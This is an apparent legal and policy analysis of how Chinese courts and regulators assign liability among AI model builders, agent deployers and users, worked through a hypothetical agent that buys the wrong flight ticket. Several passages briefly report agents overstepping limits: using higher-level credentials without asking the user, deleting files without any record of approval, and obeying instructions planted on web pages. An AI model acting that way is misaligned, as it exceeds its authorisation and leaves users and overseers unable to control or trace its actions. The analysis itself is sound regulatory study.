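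The notice rule makes this harder because it applies to providers of generative AI services. A lab that sells API access to the public is also a provider, so the doctor could send it a notice too. If the lab supplies only a few business customers, it could dispute that it is a provider, and the doctor would have to prove under the general fault rule that the lab had been careless.

What the lab must do after receiving a notice is also uncertain. *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (Xiong, 2025) argues that if a prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, changing the model's parameters can count as a necessary measure. The paper is about copyright, but its reasoning would also suit the doctor's case if courts accepted that "stopping generation" can mean repairing a model. Repairing a model costs much more than adding a word to a blocklist and may not work immediately.

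Under the fault rule, neither company pays if both were careful, and the doctor bears the loss. That could happen here, because the app maker could not repair the model, and the builder may have used the best methods available and still failed to prevent the error. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024), another Chinese law article, would avoid this for high-risk AI by imposing no-fault liability. Developers would not be the first to pay under its proposal, partly so that victims can seek relief in one place.

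The control principle therefore favours model builders when customers misuse a sound model, and app makers when the model is faulty. In practice it probably helps builders somewhat more, because the victim sees the app first, and an app's missing warning or complaints page is much easier to prove than a mistake in training.

### Free code and model weights

Courts may also find developers not liable for infringement by others if they provide, free and as open source, "部分代码模块" (some of the code modules) needed to develop AI software and publicly explain the functions and safety risks. For open-source software more generally, courts should grant "appropriate" relief after considering the licence, its restrictions, the safety measures and the amount of disclosure. The drafters' commentary, quoted in Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), justifies this treatment on the grounds that developers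 who release code for free don't profit from licensing and generally can't control what others do with it.

The text does not mention model weights. On a literal reading, these numerical values are not "code modules", and a complete model is more than a part needed for development. But the reasons for the relief also apply to weights, because a lab cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Under Article 2, courts must also distinguish open models from closed ones. So labs that publish weights can make a good case for the general relief, but should not count on the specific exemption for code.

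The lawyer You Yunting (2026), in *最高院出台新规*, assumes that open-weight models can qualify but doubts that many now do. He checked the licences for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, and found disclaimers of warranty and liability but no account of what the models are for or how they might fail. He recommends adding intended uses, known limits, forbidden uses and a way to report flaws. His test may be too strict, because the Court Opinions call for public disclosure but don't require it to be in the licence, so a lab could publish the information in the model's documentation instead.

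Disclosure is also a better excuse for some harms than for others. A warning that a model can generate fake voices may reasonably shift responsibility to a person who uses the model for fraud. A warning is a weaker excuse for a defect that the lab introduced in training and could have found by testing. In the Guangming Daily commentary *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, Fang (2026) supports the Court Opinions but criticises them for leaving unclear how courts should judge fault and where the exemptions for open and closed models end.

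### Proving fault inside a closed system

A victim may know that a chatbot's statement is false but be unable to show why the model produced it, because the builder has the training records and the provider has the operating logs. If the victim must prove carelessness, the fault rule could protect the companies that disclose the least.

The Court Opinions set rules on evidence for these disputes. In copyright cases, the owner must first show that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how the model was trained and how it operates, as Guangming Online's *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (2026) reports. In AI disputes generally, courts can collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain itself, and can call on technical investigators and other experts.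 If a party refuses without good reason to hand over records it controls, the court may accept the other side's claim about what they contain.

These rules give companies a strong reason to keep the training records that regulators also want. They are still weaker than presumed fault, because the claimant must first give the court some reason to investigate. Even with every log, an expert may find that nobody can explain a particular output. And when a victim sues only the app maker, the most useful records may belong to a model builder that is not in the case. The court's power to collect evidence itself then matters more than any inference it could draw against the app maker.

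## What the provider rules mean for companies that deploy AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans a task and carries it out with tools, such as a browser, a payment account or a company's files. It can cause harm without generating unlawful text. If it pays the wrong person or deletes a folder, for example, there is no unlawful content to block or take down. The Interim Measures mostly regulate content, and Sarah Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that the measures gave only limited guidance on agents.

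Agents also spread control across more parties. One company may train the model, a second may write the agent's instructions and connect its tools, and a third may run the website where the agent acts, while the user decides which accounts the agent can access. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), Zhao Jingwu, who teaches law at Beihang University, adds to this list outsiders who plant malicious content on web pages that agents read. Zhao argues that lawmakers can no longer just place the main duties on providers and developers because they have the most control.

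Some agents exceed the permissions they were given. In November 2026 the China Academy of Industrial Internet warned of agents that find and use higher-level credentials without asking the user, according to People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026). These actions can trigger deletions but leave no record of approval.

The exemption for internal use also works badly for agents. When a company's employees use a chatbot, they can check its answers before anyone outside sees them. If the company lets an agent pay suppliers or edit customers' records, outsiders can lose money even though the company offers no AI service to the public. The Interim Measures would probably not apply, and anyone harmed would have to rely on contract, the fault rule and other laws on data and network security.

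### The Agent Opinions

On 8 May 2026 the CAC issued implementation opinions on AI agents (Agent Opinions) with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. A CAC official said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control, according to Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026).

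Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation of the framework. Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make by itself. Users must know about the agent's autonomous actions and have the final say over them, and the agent must stay within its authorisation.

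Point 6 does not assign specific decisions to its classes, so companies have to work out for themselves where a payment or a deletion belongs. The user's final say is also hard to apply to autonomous actions. In Ma and Zhang (2026), *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, Pan Helin, who sits on an MIIT expert committee, describes it as a right of veto. A user can veto a payment before it goes through, but a veto is useless once an agent has deleted a file that has no backup. To respect the user's final say, a company's agent would have to ask the user before taking any step it cannot undo.

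Point 11 of the Agent Opinions divides agents by where they are used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to permit, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. The Agent Opinions do not explain how a company would recall software, though the obvious ways would be to withdraw it or force an update. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, they rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

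They name developers, development platforms, distribution platforms and service providers. The Interim Measures do not name developers separately. But the passage that names developers encourages companies to join voluntary credit evaluations, and it gives developers no specific duty to test or repair a model.

Accounts of the Agent Opinions differ on their date and status. Sarah Zhao places them among three regulatory developments of July 2026 that mark a shift to more detailed and operational rules. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines" and dates them to 8 May. The text supports Xinhua, since it sets no penalties or date of entry into force, and many of its sentences begin with "explore", "encourage" or "guide". Under point 11, regulators impose filing, testing and recalls in accordance with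 existing laws and standards, so they need a legal basis elsewhere. A company cannot be fined for breaching the Agent Opinions alone, although regulators will probably follow them when applying binding rules.

The MIIT has since used a stronger tool, the network access licence, to regulate phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. Under a notice of 6 November 2026, makers of these devices, which need the licence, must have the agent's compatibility tested during licensing, assess the risk of fraud and report major changes, according to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they accept calls from agents, Xinhua reports. A phone maker that adds another company's agent to its device therefore has its own duties, which the regulator can enforce through the licence.

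Companies have also made promises to each other. TechNode reported in July that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and 28 other internet companies were the first to sign a pact on personal data in agents. Twenty organisations, including Huawei and Ant, launched a broader pact at the World Internet Conference in November, according to People's Daily Online.

### An agent that buys the wrong ticket

Suppose firm A trains a model and sells API access to any developer who registers. Firm B uses the model to build a booking agent for the public. A user asks for a flight to Shanghai on Friday, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for Saturday with the user's stored card.

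Both firms are probably providers under the Interim Measures. Firm A must complete service filing and is responsible for its training data, while Firm B must register its app, sign a user agreement and handle complaints. None of these duties covers the purchase. The accuracy duty in Article 4 comes closest, if a wrong date in a booking request counts as output. The Article 14 duty to correct a model applies to illegal content, which does not include a ticket booked for Saturday.

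The Agent Opinions fit the case better. If B displayed the date and price and the user tapped "confirm", the user had the final say. If the agent bought the ticket under a general permission to "arrange my trip", B would have to show that the permission covered the purchase. B also cannot be certain that self-assessment is enough, because point 11 does not list travel or payments among its lower-risk examples.

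To get the money back, the user would probably sue B under their contract. The agent itself has no legal personality, as the Hangzhou court held about the chatbot that promised to pay. Article 929 of the Civil Code governs contracts to handle someone else's affairs, and a court might apply it to a booking service. Under it, a paid service must compensate the user for losses caused by its fault, while a free one must do so only for losses it causes intentionally or through gross negligence. Either must pay for losses caused by exceeding its authority, so how the user worded the permission could decide the case.

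A claim against A would be harder because the user has no contract with A and would have to prove that A was careless. The notice rule in the Court Opinions would not help the user, since it protects interests such as reputation and privacy. B could try to recover its loss from A, but the API contract may exclude that.

| Party | What the rules and guidance assign | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
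| Firm A, which trained the model | Service filing, lawful training data and measures to improve accuracy | Whether it must repair a model that misreads dates but generates nothing illegal; its share of the loss |
| Firm B, which built the agent | Registration, user agreement and complaints channel; keeping the agent within its authorisation, though only as policy | Which purchases need confirmation; what records of the agent's actions to keep |
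| The user | Lawful use; probably the loss from a mistaken instruction or a wrong booking that they knowingly confirmed | How closely to check an agent advertised as needing no supervision |

### The same task without firm B

A user could also install OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on their own computer. People in China were using it before the Agent Opinions appeared, and Xinhua illustrated its report on the Opinions with a picture of a phone running OpenClaw in Zhejiang province in March 2026.

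If OpenClaw calls A's API, A is still a provider of the model, but no company takes B's place, so none registers the app or offers a complaints channel for it. The software's default settings and the user's choices determine which purchases need confirmation. If the user also downloads the model's weights and runs it locally, there may be no provider at all.

The people who wrote the agent's code are unlikely to be liable. Publishing code is not clearly a service under the Interim Measures, and the open-source relief in the Court Opinions may protect them. The user would probably bear the cost of the wrong ticket. If the agent deleted a client's files instead, the client could sue the user, and the court would ask whether the user was careless in giving the agent access to the files.

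A cloud company that rents out OpenClaw ready to use can count as a provider, because it offers the public a service. The Agent Opinions also cover distribution platforms and the security of extension tools, so regulators have a reason to watch sites that supply add-ons. These measures would miss an agent that someone copies from a friend and alters at home. Zhao Jingwu observes that some users already break the limits that providers put on agents. He would give developers, providers, deployers and users duties that match their actual control over the risk. He would also require logs of what agents do and plain warnings about permissions. An open-source project can supply the warnings and a logging function, but no one can make sure that users leave the logging on.

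### Humanlike services and the withdrawals by Doubao and Qwen

China has moved beyond policy to binding rules in one area, humanlike AI services. The CAC and four other agencies wrote interim measures that took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services to the public that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are excluded unless they involve such interaction, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

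Providers must not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent, and they must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI. Xinhua adds that providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and must step in when a user shows extreme emotion or faces a major financial loss. Filtering individual answers would not be enough, because the prohibitions concern a service's design and its effect on the user over time.

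Shortly before these measures took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would withdraw their agent features on 15 July. Qwen disabled "humanlike interactive agents and user-created agent functions" five days earlier, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026). Both apps had let users turn a general chatbot into a named tutor, assistant or companion with a fixed personality. Many of these agents resembled characters more than systems that book flights, although users could also customise them for tasks.

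Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason for closing the feature. Chen reports no reason from Qwen, though the wording of Qwen's notice matches the subject of the new measures. Tencent's Yuanbao had withdrawn a similar feature on 30 June. Observers made the link to regulation. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said in *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (Song and Wen, 2026) that the main cause was the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. He thinks that companies cannot tell when a conversation becomes emotional interaction, so some preferred to close the feature. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst whom Ma and Zhang interviewed, agreed that compliance could have been a factor but also suggested that the companies wanted to spend less on features with little commercial value.

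The timing makes regulation a likely cause, but it does not rule out Liu's commercial explanation. Doubao had begun charging for office features in late June. Neither company left the agent business, and the humanlike measures still do not cover task agents without emotional interaction.

### The case for duties on deployers

The best reason to regulate deployers is that they choose an agent's permissions and tools. Firm B can limit how much its agent spends and make it ask before paying. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can impose credit ceilings, access limits and shutdowns. Deployers hold most of these controls, and a spending limit caps the damage even if nobody knows why the model made a mistake. But B cannot repair a model that confuses dates or obeys instructions hidden on a web page, and a spending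 limit won't stop an agent from booking a Saturday ticket instead of a Friday one if it costs no more. It is reasonable to make B responsible for confirmation screens and spending limits, but not for every fault in A's model.

Deployers also tend to know what the agent is for. A model developer may sell the same model to two companies, one building an agent for a game studio and the other for a hospital, and only the hospital's supplier knows that an error could change a patient's dose. The Agent Opinions depend on this knowledge when they match supervision to the setting. The knowledge is less useful for a general assistant, whose users can ask for almost anything. Even a specialised deployer needs to know where the model tends to fail, and the developer may know that much better than the deployer does.

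Regulators can reach deployers more easily than they can reach a foreign lab or scattered volunteers, because a deployer has an app, customers and usually an office in China. Shanghai's internet regulator announced in June that it had removed more than 14,000 non-compliant agents from platforms, according to Ma and Zhang. But a deployer that regulators can easily reach may still be unable to comply. If Xue is right that compliance costs led ByteDance and Alibaba to close features, a start-up with ten employees would have even more reason to do so. The Agent Opinions propose third-party testing and mutual recognition of results, which could let small firms rely on a test that someone else has already paid for. That would help only if the test covered the underlying model as well as the app.

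Finally, duties on deployers do not restrict research. A university can train a model without asking a regulator, and a start-up can abandon a bad idea before it has to file anything. But a model's dangerous capabilities exist before anyone offers it as a service. Zhao Jingwu warns that agents can search for security flaws and write phishing emails without tiring, while defenders still depend on people. A lab could lose control of such a system during testing, or a thief could steal it. Duties on deployers cannot prevent that harm, because the system has no deployer yet. Only a few labs train models of that kind, so a rule limited to them would not affect most research.

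### Other ways to divide the duties

Chinese legal scholars, including Zhao Jingwu, proposed separate duties for developers, providers and users in a draft with no official status, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2024). Developers would have to improve their training data (Article 45), while providers would handle unlawful content and labels (Articles 47 and 48). Both would assess security risks before offering a product (Article 42). Users would have to obey the law and be liable for their own use.

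Article 33 is the most useful provision in the booking case. B would have to tell users about the agent's limits and risks, and A would have to help B do so. A would then have to tell B, for example, how often the model confuses dates.

The draft also sets stricter duties for "critical AI", including foundation models that reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". Their developers would need a security team, an emergency plan and a risk assessment every year. These duties come closer to regulating model builders than anything in the Interim Measures. But if a model must meet all three criteria, they would not cover a powerful model used only inside the lab. The draft has no separate category for deployers, so B would still be a provider.

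Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, its maker must also evaluate it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. B could therefore rely on a legal duty when it asks A about the model's limits. These duties generally apply to models placed on the EU market, so the Act too has limited reach over a model that stays inside a lab.

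China's own plans are less specific. The national five-year plan calls for exploring rules on the rights and responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users, as the Supreme People's Court noted when it published the Court Opinions. The plan does not set out which duties each group should have.

### Where legislation stands

China still has no national law dedicated to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed on 4 November. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The NDRC promised in July to speed up work on an AI law, as IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports, and one of its officials repeated the commitment in November. Xinhua listed no AI law among the bills that leaders of the national legislature's standing committee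 reviewed on 4 November.

Agent rules may arrive before that law. Zhao Jingwu reports that a new national plan for digital development through 2030 calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and humanlike services. According to Xinhua, Beijing's regulator had already accepted filings for phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao by October, and the city was considering different levels of supervision for different agents. If national filing follows the same approach, companies that offer agents will have to explain to a regulator what their products are allowed to do. They will still need to rely on their contracts to make model suppliers explain anything they can't explain themselves.
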